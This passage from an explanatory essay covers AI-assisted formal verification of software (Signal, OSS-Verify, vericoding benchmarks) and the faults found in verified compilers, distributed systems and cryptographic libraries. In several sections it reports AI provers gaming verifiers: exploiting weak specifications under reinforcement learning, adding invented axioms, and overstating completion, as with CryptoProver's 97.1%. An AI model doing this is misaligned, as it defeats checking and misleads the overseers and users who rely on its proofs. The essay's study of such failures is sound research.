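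Even a good trial of that kind would only put an upper bound on the tested attacker's chance of success. Suppose a model attacks a system 100 times and fails every time. If its true chance of success were 3% per run, it would fail all 100 times only about 5% of the time, so the trial suggests that its chance is probably below 3%. But an attacker with a 3% chance per run would have a 1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 95%, chance of getting in at least once in another 100 runs. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost $168, and at that price 100 runs would cost about $17,000.

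The limit also applies only to the attacker in the trial. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time on Zero Energy, but its successor succeeded in every completed run, so someone who had tested only the first model might have thought the network secure. Testers therefore have to repeat their trials with each new generation of attackers, whereas a proof remains valid for whatever it covers.

The most useful next trial would combine the two designs. Testers could give a 2026 model the root access that the HACMS red team had and let it attack the same system on seL4 and on a kernel without a proof, with the same budget and with hardware attacks allowed. ARIA may produce something close to this under its 2026 call for verified software, in which an independent red team attacks the funded teams' work during every eight-week cycle. Those attacks will reveal more about unconstrained agents if the red team uses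 the strongest models available.

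## Experiments with AI that writes verified software

Verifying seL4 took roughly a person-year for every 770 lines of C, and at that rate hardening much of the world's infrastructure is infeasible. AI models might be able to write the proofs instead, and in 2026 several teams tried this on software that people use.

### How a model and a proof checker work together

A person first writes the specification, often with a model's help. A model then writes the program and a proof that the program meets the specification. The proof checker either accepts the proof or returns an error, which usually shows the step that failed and what was left to prove there. The model uses the error to revise the proof or the program, then tries again until the checker accepts the proof or the budget runs out.

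For the faulty transfer program, the checker would return the unproved statement *T* + *a* = *T*, which arises when Alice pays herself. The model has to work out from this that the program is wrong, repair it and try again.

The model could also cheat. It could declare *T* + *a* = *T* to be an axiom, which the checker accepts without proof, or narrow the specification to transfers between different accounts. *Maestro* (2026), which describes a team of AI agents that develop Lean proofs together, includes instructions against both. The agent that writes the program may not attempt the proof, change the specification or add axioms. It may edit only the marked blocks of code, and it may not make the program slower just to make the proof easier.

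A model can ignore its instructions, so other software has to check the result. The system in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) audits the axioms that a finished proof depends on and sends the proof for a fresh review. These checks catch added axioms but don't establish whether the original specification was any good.

People used to guide the proof as well. *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, by an engineer at the verification company Galois, describes an early version of Anthropic's coding agent that could complete many complex steps by itself but still needed him as a "project manager". Later systems need much less guidance, and their users now spend most of their effort on specifications.

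### Success rates on short tasks

Vericoding means giving a model a formal specification and having it write both the program and the proof. In the first version of the vericoding benchmark, from 2025, models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Dafny hands routine logic to an automatic solver, while Lean proofs usually have to spell out more of the steps. The tasks also differ between languages, so the gap in success rates is only a rough measure of how the languages compare.

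Those rates predate the models of late 2025 that Donaldson credits with a step change. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) gives newer figures for Lean. On a pilot set of vericoding tasks, one model solved 46.2% by reading the errors and trying again, and 69.2% when Tan's software split each proof into smaller goals and revised the failed parts. So a good deal of the improvement can come from organising the search better, without a better model. But the pilot set may have had only 13 tasks, since both percentages fit that number, and on a larger Lean benchmark the method solved just 7 of 42 tasks that the model had previously failed.

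Tan also built a benchmark from an existing project to verify a cryptography library that Signal uses, and in May 2026 he described the results on it as weak. At that point, performance on short exercises was evidently a poor predictor of performance on a real library, at least for a system of this size.

Benchmark scores can mislead in other ways. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT* describes successes that depended on information the rules should have excluded, and failures caused by a broken scoring system.

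### Specifications that are too easy to satisfy

Tan's most useful result for infrastructure is a failure he calls specification hacking. He trained a model to write Dafny programs by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever the verifier accepted its work. Its score rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, but he then found that the model was exploiting weak specifications instead of solving the tasks. For example, if a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it.

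Tan removed the tasks with weak specifications and let the model read the verifier's errors and retry. The pass rate then rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. Because the tasks had changed, the two sets of figures don't show how much of the 58.1% was cheating. But the experiments are evidence that a model can find weak specifications without hostile intent, because training rewards whatever the verifier accepts. This makes weak specifications a more immediate worry than flaws in proof checkers.

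A specification can also be vacuous, or true only because it never applies. Suppose a model specifies that whenever a transfer of more than the sender's balance succeeds, the total stays the same. The faulty transfer program meets this specification because it refuses every such transfer. The proof is one line long and the checker accepts it, but the self-transfer bug remains. A tired reviewer might well read the specification as a guarantee that the total is conserved.

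One defence against a vacuous specification is to put a known bug into the program and see whether the proof fails. The proof of the faulty transfer program would still go through, which would show that the specification is vacuous.

### AlphaProof Code and the Signal protocol

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used this check in the most demanding of the 2026 experiments, which it announced on 10 November. The target was libsignal, the library that encrypts messages in the Signal app. WhatsApp and Google Messages also rely on Signal's protocol. DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Code, is a group of AI agents that work with human experts and write their proofs in Lean. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* and ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) describe the main steps:

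1. The researchers set the scope and wrote instructions for agents that would draft specifications, write proofs and coordinate the work.
2. Agents described the machine in Lean, including what each instruction of an Arm processor does and how Linux runs a program.
3. Researchers and several models translated Signal's security goals into formal specifications. Human experts reviewed every one.
4. Agents running on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon model wrote the proofs. About 1.2 million lines concern the protocol, and another 5.3 million show that the compiled program does what the specifications require.
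5. Agents audited the result and flagged about 1% of it for people to check.

The work took four weeks. Like the full seL4 proof, it reaches the binary, so a faulty compiler could not invalidate it.

The proofs cover two parts of the protocol, according to Libnanews' *Signal* (2026). PQXDH lets two people agree on a shared secret even if one is offline. The Triple Ratchet keeps changing the keys during a conversation to limit how many messages a stolen key exposes. The proved properties include confidentiality, authentication, and protection of messages sent before and after a temporary break-in. The proofs assume that the basic cryptographic operations work as intended.

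The proof covers one library compiled for one kind of processor, not the whole Signal app or the phone it runs on. Tom's Hardware points out that it probably wouldn't catch malicious code added to the app to copy messages. The proof protects another app's users only if that app runs the same code, though ETV Bharat's headline extends the result to WhatsApp.

People also have to trust about 26,000 lines that describe the machine and state the specifications. That is one trusted line for every 250 lines of proof, but about three times the length of seL4's C code. A mistake in those lines could make the proof meaningless, so the experts' review is very important.

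To test the specifications, the team reintroduced two real bugs that Signal had already fixed, using a separate copy of the code. Both times the system produced a checked proof that the faulty version was insecure, which rules out a completely vacuous specification. This is weak evidence about subtler weaknesses, because specifications that caught only half of such bugs would still catch both of these one time in four. The bugs were also known in advance, and a better test would be for outsiders to plant many bugs in secret.

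DeepMind found no new flaws in the parts of Signal that it analysed, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind used AI to test Signal’s encryption*. Signal's code was an unusually good starting point. Xataka's *Verificar el código de Signal era un reto que llevaba años*, relaying an article in WIRED, notes that Signal's earlier verification work gave DeepMind a head start and that DeepMind has not disclosed the cost of the computing. The four weeks are therefore impressive, but they don't show what it would cost per line to verify ordinary software.

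The researchers wrote that "once proofs become cheap, the hard question is what to prove", and that most of their effort went into specifications. One of them, Swarat Chaudhuri, told WIRED that he didn't want AI to set the goals as well as write the proofs, because it would then be marking exams it had written.

### Proofs built on existing tests

Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, published a project called OSS-Verify in October 2026. They avoided writing specifications by relying on fuzzing, which is running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Many open-source libraries already have a fuzz harness, a short program that feeds such inputs to the library.

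OSS-Verify automatically turns each harness into a theorem that, for every input smaller than 64 MB, the harness finishes without crashing. The compiler adds checks that turn illegal memory accesses into crashes, so the theorem also rules out memory errors in any code the harness runs. A Claude agent writes the proof in Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. If the agent finds a bug, it repairs the library and proves the theorem for the repaired version. The scoring penalises repairs and the team audits them, because an agent could otherwise succeed by deleting any code that might crash.

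The agent produced proofs for 239 harnesses in 123 libraries, typically about 600,000 lines each, and found hundreds of bugs. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* mentions one in an image decoder that random testing would be unlikely to reach, because it appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory.

Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, object that nobody wrote these harnesses to serve as specifications. Their group has worked on fuzzing for a decade. They illustrate the problem with a small library that reads data from a stream in pieces. Simplified, its reading function is:

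```
read(wanted):
    if position >= size: stop
    if wanted > size: wanted = size
    copy `wanted` bytes, starting at `position`
    position = position + wanted
```

The third line should limit the request to the bytes that remain, *size* − *position*. Suppose the stream holds 64 bytes and a program asks for 40 bytes twice. The first read copies bytes 1 to 40. The second also passes the check, since 40 is less than 64, and tries to copy bytes 41 to 80. The last 16 lie outside the stream and might hold somebody else's data.

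The harness in their example opens the stream, reads once and closes it. On the first read the position is zero, so the limit is correct and the harness never crashes. The proof is valid, but the bug remains for any program that reads twice.

Lim and colleagues use an illustrative library, so they show that such a gap can exist but not how often it occurs in the 123 real ones. Their remedy is a harness that can turn its input into any legal sequence of calls to the library. A proof about the harness therefore covers every program that uses the library correctly. They have published such harnesses for 29 libraries as a challenge to others. These proofs will be harder because they must cover sequences of any length.

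OSS-Verify also has a narrower range than readers might infer from its numbers. It handles only single-threaded programs, compiled for RISC-V processors in a modelled version of Linux. Most servers use Intel or AMD chips, so they don't run the verified binary. They still benefit from the bug fixes, which apply to the source code.

### Projects on systems code, including Keystone

Some of the projects closest to infrastructure have barely started. Keystone, a collaboration between Imperial College London and the Swiss university EPFL, aims to build verified software for serving large language models, which means running a model and returning its replies. ARIA funds it as part of its effort to make society more resilient. Donaldson, who works on Keystone, wrote in late 2026 that he had recently started on the project and wanted to find out how much of the promise of formal methods could be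 realised. His evidence so far is a sizeable proof in theoretical computer science, which he finished very quickly with AI even though he had never used Lean. The proof is better evidence of how easily a newcomer can start than of whether the software Keystone wants to build is feasible.

FlashProve, a prototype from Anthropic and several partners, addresses a related problem. It produces a cryptographic proof that a particular language model generated a particular reply, so that a provider can't secretly substitute a cheaper model. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026), the team proved in Lean that one slow program for checking these proofs accepts only what the theorem covers. A faster C++ program, meant for daily use, agreed with the slow one on every test, though testing is weaker than proof. Anthropic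 also doesn't promise that its paper, its Lean description and the running code match, so people have to read the Lean statements to check. Producing the proofs takes about 72 times as much computing per GPU as running the model normally.

HighVoltage is an attempt to use AI to verify code inside the Linux kernel. RAND's centre for AI and security funds it, and Galois' *High Voltage* describes the plan but reports no results yet. The project targets the roughly 1,200 lines that set up a connection in WireGuard, which encrypts traffic for private networks and some industrial control systems. Galois will use established tools in Rocq, while the company Math, Inc. tries the same task in Lean. At the rate seL4 was verified, the job would take one person about a year and a half, and Galois hopes to finish in days or weeks. If it fails, it will publish a detailed account of what blocked it.

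Even a complete proof of the WireGuard code would leave a large gap, because it would exclude only the flaws inside that code. The rest of the Linux kernel runs with the same full control of the machine, so an attacker who exploits a flaw elsewhere in the kernel can interfere with the proved code.

Work on cryptography is further along. Microsoft is writing new algorithms in Rust for SymCrypt, the library that Windows and the Azure cloud use, and proving them correct in Lean, as its *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* explains. In slides by Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, a member of that team says that they verify code faster than they can write it. Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero (2026) describe a similar pipeline in *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, in which tools translate production Rust code into Lean, libraries supply the mathematical definitions,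 and commercial AI provers complete the proofs.

Estimates of how much labour AI saves vary widely. Lean's June presentation mentioned a proof about the safety rules of Move, a smart contract language. The proof took 27 working days with AI, against an estimated five to six months without it, so it was four or five times as fast. According to its title, *CompCert4Lean* (2026) used parallel coding agents to move an entire verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. The original took experts years, but the agents could copy from that work, whereas new software has no earlier version to copy.

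### Whether the old limits of scale are gone

Galois makes the strongest version of the claim in *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This*, arguing that if AI can automate proofs, verification can scale and security may no longer depend on a race to patch flaws. Donaldson divides the problem of scale into the size of proofs, the limits of automatic algorithms, the tools needed for real programming languages, and the people needed to do the work.

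AI has made the most progress on writing long proofs. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Anthropic's model wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days to prove the theorem, a famous result in number theory. Almost nobody could have paid people to write that much. But if the quadratic growth in effort that Heiser describes also holds for proofs by AI, the computing needed for large specifications will still be expensive. Lim and colleagues write that OSS-Verify still has to reduce the cost of generating proofs, among other things.

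Most interesting questions about programs with unlimited memory have no general algorithm that always answers them, and AI cannot change this, but a model can often find a proof for a particular program. Dafny's automatic solver makes a first proof easier, which probably helps to explain the high vericoding rate, but its success can depend on irrelevant details. Donaldson reports that Amazon's cloud division saw proved code stop verifying after small and seemingly unrelated edits, which delayed some deployments. Lean proofs take more work to write, but a model can now do that work.

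The tools have improved less evenly, and research tools often leave out features of real programming languages. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* explains that the company's pipeline handles only safe Rust, while parts of Signal's software rely heavily on unsafe Rust, which lets the programmer bypass the language's memory rules. AlphaProof Code avoided this problem by proving facts about the compiled binary, but this required a detailed model of the processor, which people have to trust. These experiments have mostly not covered concurrent programs, in which several threads share data, although much of the software in banks and power companies' control rooms is concurrent.

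The last limit Donaldson describes is the shortage of people with the right skills. His own experience with Lean suggests that AI has greatly lowered the skill needed to produce a proof. But DeepMind still needed experts to review every specification for Signal, and a Lean expert doesn't necessarily know how a hospital's or water company's software should behave. People with the knowledge to review specifications would be scarce if everyone tried to harden their systems at once.

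The experiments that scaled furthest all avoided this shortage. OSS-Verify took its specifications from existing tests. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, models translated 97% of 1,276 statements and their proofs from Rocq to Lean, a task where the original determines what counts as correct. Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* describes a tool that generated 16,748 checks for Rust's standard library, of which 11,970 passed. These checks involved no proofs by AI, and all of them used the same simple property, the absence of certain kinds of undefined behaviour such as illegal memory access. None of these methods can specify which traffic a firewall should block, because no earlier version or general rule determines that.

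Mathematics has the same advantage, which makes its successes a poor guide to software. In November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician published a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, in 17 million lines of Lean that nobody could read. The communities around Lean accepted it within about a day, after running several independent checkers and certifying that the statement was the right one, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checkers have themselves been proved unable to accept an incorrect proof. The same procedure would work for a proof about software, but the statement would be harder to certify. Mathematicians had agreed for more than a century on what the Riemann Hypothesis says, while the statement for Signal's library and its machine runs to 26,000 new lines.

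Unreadable proofs are a bigger problem when the program changes. Donaldson quotes a 1979 critique of formal verification by DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis, who saw no reason to think that verifying a modified program would be easier than verifying the original. If an AI wrote a proof that no person understands, the program's owner also depends on an AI to repair it.

Some evidence suggests that owners can manage this. Signal has smaller proofs about the core of its newer encryption code. Cryspen's *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* says that these proofs run automatically whenever the code changes, and that Signal's engineers can maintain and extend them. The SymCrypt team has to adapt its proofs as programmers rewrite the code for new hardware. But neither case involves a proof millions of lines long about a binary, where recompiling the same source with a newer compiler can change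 the instructions that the proof describes.

A flaw in the specification or the unproved code can still need a patch within the 24 hours that the Swiss authorities want. If repairing the proof afterwards takes a week, the operator has to choose between running code with a known flaw and running code that nobody has yet verified. Most would sensibly install the patch, so a system sold as verified would be unverified for that week.

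## Verified compilers, network and cloud software in use, and the faults found in them

People have relied on some verified software since long before AI could write proofs. Users, testers and critics have found faults in it, and the locations of those faults are better evidence about hardening than any laboratory trial.

### What is in use, and what the proofs cover

CompCert is a compiler that translates C, the language of most operating systems, into the instructions a processor runs. Compiler mistakes matter for security, and *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* mentions one that affected an old version of the Linux kernel and might have let attackers gain extra privileges. CompCert's theorem is a refinement, like seL4's. If the C program has a well-defined meaning, the compiled program does only what the C program allows. The theorem doesn't fix errors in the C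 program, so the faulty transfer program would compile into an equally faulty one.

CompCert has 42,000 lines of Rocq, formerly called Coq. According to Donaldson, about 6,000 of these are the compiler, 4,000 describe the languages it reads and writes, and the other 32,000 are proof. The proof took six person-years. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* says that only a few safety-critical projects use the compiler, partly because its output can run slower. Other compilers use aggressive, unverified optimisations.

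Verified cryptography is much more widely used. HACL*, a library from the French institute Inria, Microsoft Research and Carnegie Mellon University, is part of Firefox and Linux. According to *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026), it has 245,000 lines in F*, a language for writing programs together with proofs, from which tools generate 135,000 lines of C and assembly. The proofs cover memory safety and agreement with a mathematical definition of each algorithm. Bhargavan helped to create HACL* and co-founded Cryspen, which sells verified cryptography.

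Peng (2024), in *Formal Verification of AWS-LibCrypto*, describes proofs that Amazon wrote with Galois for the C, Intel-type and Arm code in AWS-LibCrypto, Amazon's cryptographic library. *Verified Cryptographic Code for Everybody* explains that the proofs for one encryption method and one hash function, which computes a short fingerprint of a message, apply only to messages of certain fixed lengths. A proof for 16-byte messages covers all 2¹²⁸ possible contents, which no test could do, but it doesn't cover 17-byte messages unless the team also chose that length. The team picked lengths that exercise every branch of the code, so a fault at another length is unlikely, but that conclusion relies on judgement, as testing does.

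Message parsers, which read incoming data and work out its parts, are a natural target for attackers because they handle data from untrusted senders. Microsoft's EverParse tool generates parsers from a description of the message format and proves that they are memory-safe and accept only well-formed messages. Microsoft researchers reported in 2022 that the Windows kernel used such parsers for nearly 100 kinds of message, mostly in the software that connects virtual machines to a network.

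Amazon's largest use of proof is in authorization, the decision whether to allow each request to its cloud. Its engineers spent four years rewriting in Dafny the program that makes these decisions, and put the new one into service in 2024. They said that it ran a billion times a second. They proved that the program meets a specification, but the specification could have been wrong, so they also compared the new program with the old one on 10¹⁵ real requests, about 12 days of traffic at that rate. Matching the old program also preserves any mistakes in it that nobody has noticed.

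A customer can still write a policy that opens private files to everyone, and the program will apply it as written. Amazon has separate tools for this problem, which translate a policy into logic and use an automatic solver to check whether, for example, a stranger could read the files. These tools prove things about the customer's configuration, which is the sort of thing that went wrong in AISI's Zero Energy network.

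Amazon used a weaker method than full proof for a new component of S3, its main storage service. The engineers wrote small reference models and used automated testing to compare the real code with them, because the code changed constantly and a full proof would not have kept up. They reported in 2021 that this had stopped 16 faults from reaching customers.

### Random programs against eleven compilers

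In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) report on three years of testing compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Because nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, they compiled each one with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault. This method works only if each program has a single correct meaning. The C standard lists 191 kinds of operation that leave a program with no defined meaning, so much of the work went into generating programs that avoid them.

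"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes tests that led to more than 325 faults being reported to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler crashed on some valid program and silently produced wrong code for another. Finding both kinds of failure took a few hours for each commercial compiler.

CompCert was among the eleven. One of its faults appeared in a function that checks whether −1 is at most a value that can only be 0 or 1. The result should always be true, but the compiled program returned false. CompCert had compared them as numbers without a sign, which turns a 32-bit −1 into 4,294,967,295. This fault and five similar ones were in the front end, which first interprets the C source and was outside the proof at the time. CompCert's main developer responded by extending the proof to some of the front end.

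The researchers then used about six years of processor time to test the early-2011 version of CompCert and never found it producing wrong code. The other compilers had many faults in their middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. CompCert had none in these stages, which its proof covers.

Csmith didn't generate programs with strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or dynamically allocated memory, so the result applies to only part of C. John Regehr, who took part in the study, later wrote that confidence in CompCert still depends on whether its descriptions of C and of the processor are right.

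### Eight months on three verified distributed systems

A distributed system keeps copies of the same data on several computers so that the service keeps running if one fails. The computers need a protocol for agreeing on the order of changes, and these protocols are hard to get right. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems with verified protocols. They read the code, tested it with a tool that lost and duplicated messages, and checked each system for the faults they had found in the others.

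"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" (2017) reports 16 faults in three verified systems. Two were in specifications, three were in the verification tools and 11 were in the unproved code that connects the protocol to the network and the disk. Nine of those 11 made servers crash or hang. The study found no faults in the protocols themselves in more than eight months of searching.

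For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled a year of fault reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 faults, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one of these in each system. They declined to compare the totals, because the ordinary systems are much larger, have many more users and were inspected differently.

These two studies and the reports on cryptographic code from 2025 and 2026 describe four classes of fault: a wrong or missing specification, code outside the proof, faults in the tools, and false assumptions about the hardware or environment.

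### Wrong or missing specifications

The best-known example is in Wi-Fi. Under the WPA2 standard, a device joining a network exchanges four messages with the access point to agree on an encryption key. In 2005 researchers proved that this handshake keeps the key secret and assures each side of the other's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven showed that an attacker within radio range could read encrypted traffic anyway:

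1. The access point sends the third message. The device installs the key and starts numbering its packets.
2. The device sends the fourth message, and the attacker blocks it.
3. The access point concludes that its third message got lost and sends it again, as the standard requires.
4. The device installs the same key a second time and restarts its numbering.

The key and the packet number together determine a stream of bits, and the device encrypts the packet by flipping each bit where the stream has a 1. Reusing a packet number with the same key repeats the stream. Suppose the stream is 0110. The message 1011 becomes 1101, and the message 0010 becomes 0100. The two encrypted messages differ in their first and last bits, exactly where the originals differ. An attacker who can guess that one message was 1011 can therefore work out that the other was 0010.

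The attacker never learns the key, so both proved properties still hold. The model used in the proof left out key installation, so it had no rule about when a device may install a key. In Ammann's terms, the real devices *R* did something outside the model *M*. To fix this, a device only has to refuse to install a key it is already using.

A specification can also be wrong. ML-KEM is a standard for agreeing on keys that should withstand quantum computers, and Cryspen's libcrux library includes a version with proofs. One step divides and rounds to the nearest whole number by adding half the divisor, dividing, and dropping the remainder. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports that the specification always added 1,664, which is right for the function next to it. For an input of 1 and a divisor of 16, the correct result is (3,329 + 8)/16, or 208 after dropping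 the remainder, but the specification gives (3,329 + 1,664)/16, or 312. The article says that the specification differs from the standard on every input at all five settings it lists, but with a divisor of 2,048 the error affects only about 31% of inputs.

The program itself computed 208. Nobody had completed the proof, which would have failed at this point and exposed the mistake in the specification. Fonseca and colleagues point out that a proved component can go wrong only if the code contains a mistake and the specification or the tools contain a matching one. If one function in 20 has faulty code, one in 20 has a faulty specification, and these faults are independent, then at most one function in 400 has matching mistakes in both. The faults are less independent when the same person or AI model writes both the code and the specification after misreading a page of a standard.

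### Code outside the proof

The 2025 fault with the clearest effect on users was also in libcrux. Some Arm processors lack one of the instructions that speed up SHA-3, a standard hash function. On those chips, libcrux replaced the missing instruction with ordinary code that had no proof. GitLab's *libcrux incorrectly calculates on aarch64* (2025) explains that this code passed on the wrong arguments, which made the hashes wrong.

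Suppose Alice's phone has the instruction and Bob's doesn't. Both phones hash the same data to derive a shared key, but Bob's gets the wrong key, so he can't read her messages. Digital signatures also use the hash, and they came out invalid. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports real decryption failures in Signal, apparently from the same fault. Bhargavan wrote that he had introduced it himself, in a code path that the newer Arm machines he tested on never used. Users would have noticed this fault quickly because it stopped messages from arriving, but a fault that leaked keys would have been much harder to notice.

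Besides its generated code, the HACL* library has 1,800 lines of C stubs that adapt it to different machines. The stubs are about 1.3% the size of the generated code, but Bhargavan says that users found more faults in them than anyone found in the specifications, usually when they ran the library on a machine the developers hadn't tested.

An attacker could exploit one fault in Verdi. Its server used a line break to mark the end of each command but didn't check for line breaks inside the item names that clients sent, so it treated whatever followed one as another command. It also sent an extra reply, so later requests got replies meant for other requests. The proof covered the order in which servers carry out commands. The fault didn't contradict it, because the servers carried out the injected commands in a consistent order.

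### Faults in the tools

IronFleet's build tool ran the verifier on each file and stopped if the verifier reported errors. If the automatic solver behind the verifier crashed, the verifier printed one line reporting zero errors and a second line reporting the crash. The build tool checked only the first line, so after a solver crash it accepted any program, including one that asserted something false, and built an executable from it.

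The solver crashed because the developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries, and the user saw no warning on the screen. The study also found that pressing Ctrl-C made the verifier report success.

Fonseca and colleagues found all the critical tool faults outside the part that does the reasoning. A skipped check is a much more ordinary cause of a false result than a core flaw like Lean's, and it can be deliberate. According to Symbolic Software, the libcrux build skips slow proofs unless someone changes a setting, and none of the project's automated runs change it. One of the skipped files claimed that numbers up to 4,095 fit into a single bit, yet the project's documentation listed that file as fully verified.

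Bhargavan, writing on the same day, said that every change to the code must pass verification again before Cryspen accepts it. Symbolic Software, a rival in a bitter dispute with Cryspen, says that Cryspen blocked its account and later adopted its repairs. But it quotes the configuration lines that do the skipping, which anyone can check, so its version is stronger on this point. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, a hostile blog post, puts the share of libcrux's deployed ML-KEM code with checked proofs at 58.4%. Bhargavan himself says that not all of libcrux is verified yet.

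This class of fault becomes more pressing when AI writes the proofs. *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries* (2026) describes CryptoProver, a system that writes specifications and proofs for existing libraries without changing their code. An early version reported 97.1% of one library as done. An audit then found 11 proofs that rested on axioms the AI had invented, and five more that broke other parts of the library. At that stage, the only rules against cheating were in the model's instructions.

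### False assumptions about the hardware or environment

Verdi's developers wrote their protocol in Rocq and translated it automatically into an ordinary programming language. One function lists the changes that a server missed while it was offline. It calls itself once for each change, and each unfinished call uses some of the stack, a part of memory with a fixed limit. In Rocq a function can call itself any number of times, but on a real machine, once a server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, the server trying to update it ran out of stack and crashed.

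The study warns that a returning server could crash the others one after another in this way and bring down the whole service. An attacker who could keep one server offline for long enough might do this on purpose. The function behaved as its developers had proved, but the proof did not cover stack use.

Some PowerPC instructions contain a 16-bit number that can't go below −32,768. CompCert's hardware model left out this limit, and the compiler twice produced instructions with numbers like −44,432. The assembler, which runs next, rejected them, as the developers had relied on it to do, so nobody got a wrong program.

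Chapar's developers proved their protocol correct for a network that delivers every message once, but sent the messages by a method that can lose or repeat them. A single lost message could permanently hide an update from a server's users, and a repeated one could overwrite new data with old. The developers replied that the guarantee holds whenever its stated assumptions do, which is correct, but it does not cover an operator whose network loses packets.

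Fonseca and colleagues count the Chapar faults and the stack overflow among the 11 in the connecting code. When unproved code does not provide a guarantee that the proof relies on, the fault can often be placed either in the last class or in code outside the proof, depending on whether one blames the proof or the unproved code.

### Proved and unproved parts compared

| System | Search | Faults in proved code | Faults elsewhere |
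|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert, 2011 | Random programs | No wrong code | 6 in the front end, 2 from the processor model |
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, 2017 | Code review and testing, over eight months | None in the protocols, 1 stack overflow | 10 in connecting code, 3 in tools, 2 in specifications |
| HACL*, 2017–2026 | Ordinary use | None reported | 2 in specifications, more in C stubs |
| libcrux and hpke-rs, 2026 | Audit by a critic | None reported in running code | 9 in unproved code, 4 in specifications and proofs |

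The pattern is the same in all four rows. It is strongest for the distributed systems, because their connecting code, specifications and auxiliary tools typically came to only a few hundred lines but held nearly all the faults. It is weakest for libcrux, where people disagree about how much of the code has a proof. The information in the HACL* row comes from one of HACL*'s makers.

An operator still can't tell from this comparison how to spend money. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, Jones (2017) objected that a fair comparison would give verification and other techniques the same resources. None of these studies made that comparison. A team that tested a small protocol for several years would probably remove most of its faults as well.

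Microsoft's SymCrypt gives some support to Jones. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) reports that the attempt to prove its version of SHA-3 correct exposed a real fault. The function produces its output in blocks of eight bytes. If a program asks for 3 bytes and then 13 more, the second request should return the 5 bytes left in the first block and then the 8 bytes of the next. The faulty code wrote the 5 bytes correctly, then went back to the beginning and wrote the 8 over them, so the last 5 places kept whatever the memory had held before. A program that asks for everything at once never triggers this, but the new quantum-resistant standards require repeated requests. The SymCrypt team found the same fault independently by comparing the outputs of different versions.

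The same job has gone wrong in libcrux. RustSec's *Incorrect Output of Incremental Portable SHAKE API* (2026) reports that a function that outputs a hash in pieces dropped the first 136 or 168 bytes if a program requested more than that at once. The notice doesn't make clear whether the function had a proof.

Testing and proof also work well together. Fonseca and colleagues built a set of tests that targets only the boundary between proved and unproved code, and it detects 13 of the 16 faults. Such tests take much less work than testing a whole system, because they can skip the proved part. Kobeissi compared libcrux with Amazon's library and found the same types of failure in both. The projects differed in how they managed these failures, including whether they ran their proofs on every change and how clearly they stated what the proofs cover.

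None of this measures resistance to attack very well, because researchers and ordinary users found nearly all of these faults while looking for wrong answers and crashes. Few attackers have had a reason to study CompCert or three research prototypes. HACL* is a better test, since Firefox and Linux are attractive targets, but an attacker who wants to get into a browser usually has easier ways than its cryptography. A long period without reported attacks isn't strong evidence either. Wi-Fi is one of the most widely used protocols in the world, yet 12 years passed between its proof and the first publication of the attack. An AI agent that can cheaply and repeatedly read all the unproved code around a proof will show how much of the good record came from attackers' lack of interest.

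### Why correct parts do not make a correct whole

A proof about a component usually has the form "if the input satisfies *P*, the output satisfies *Q*". The next component's proof has the same form but starts from its own condition *P′*. The two proofs combine into one about the pair only if *Q* implies *P′*. If nobody proves this link, both proofs can be correct and the pair can still fail.

IronFleet's library guarantees that all servers carry out requests in the same order. A payment service built on it would also need each request to be carried out only once, because networks repeat messages and clients resend them. The library did discard repeats, but its specification didn't require it to. Fonseca and colleagues disabled that feature by changing seven lines, and the altered library still passed verification. With that version, a request to pay Bob 30 could move 60, and the total of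 all balances would stay the same. IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a fault, since the payment service could discard repeats itself. Either arrangement works, but payments can be repeated if each team assumes the other is discarding the repeats.

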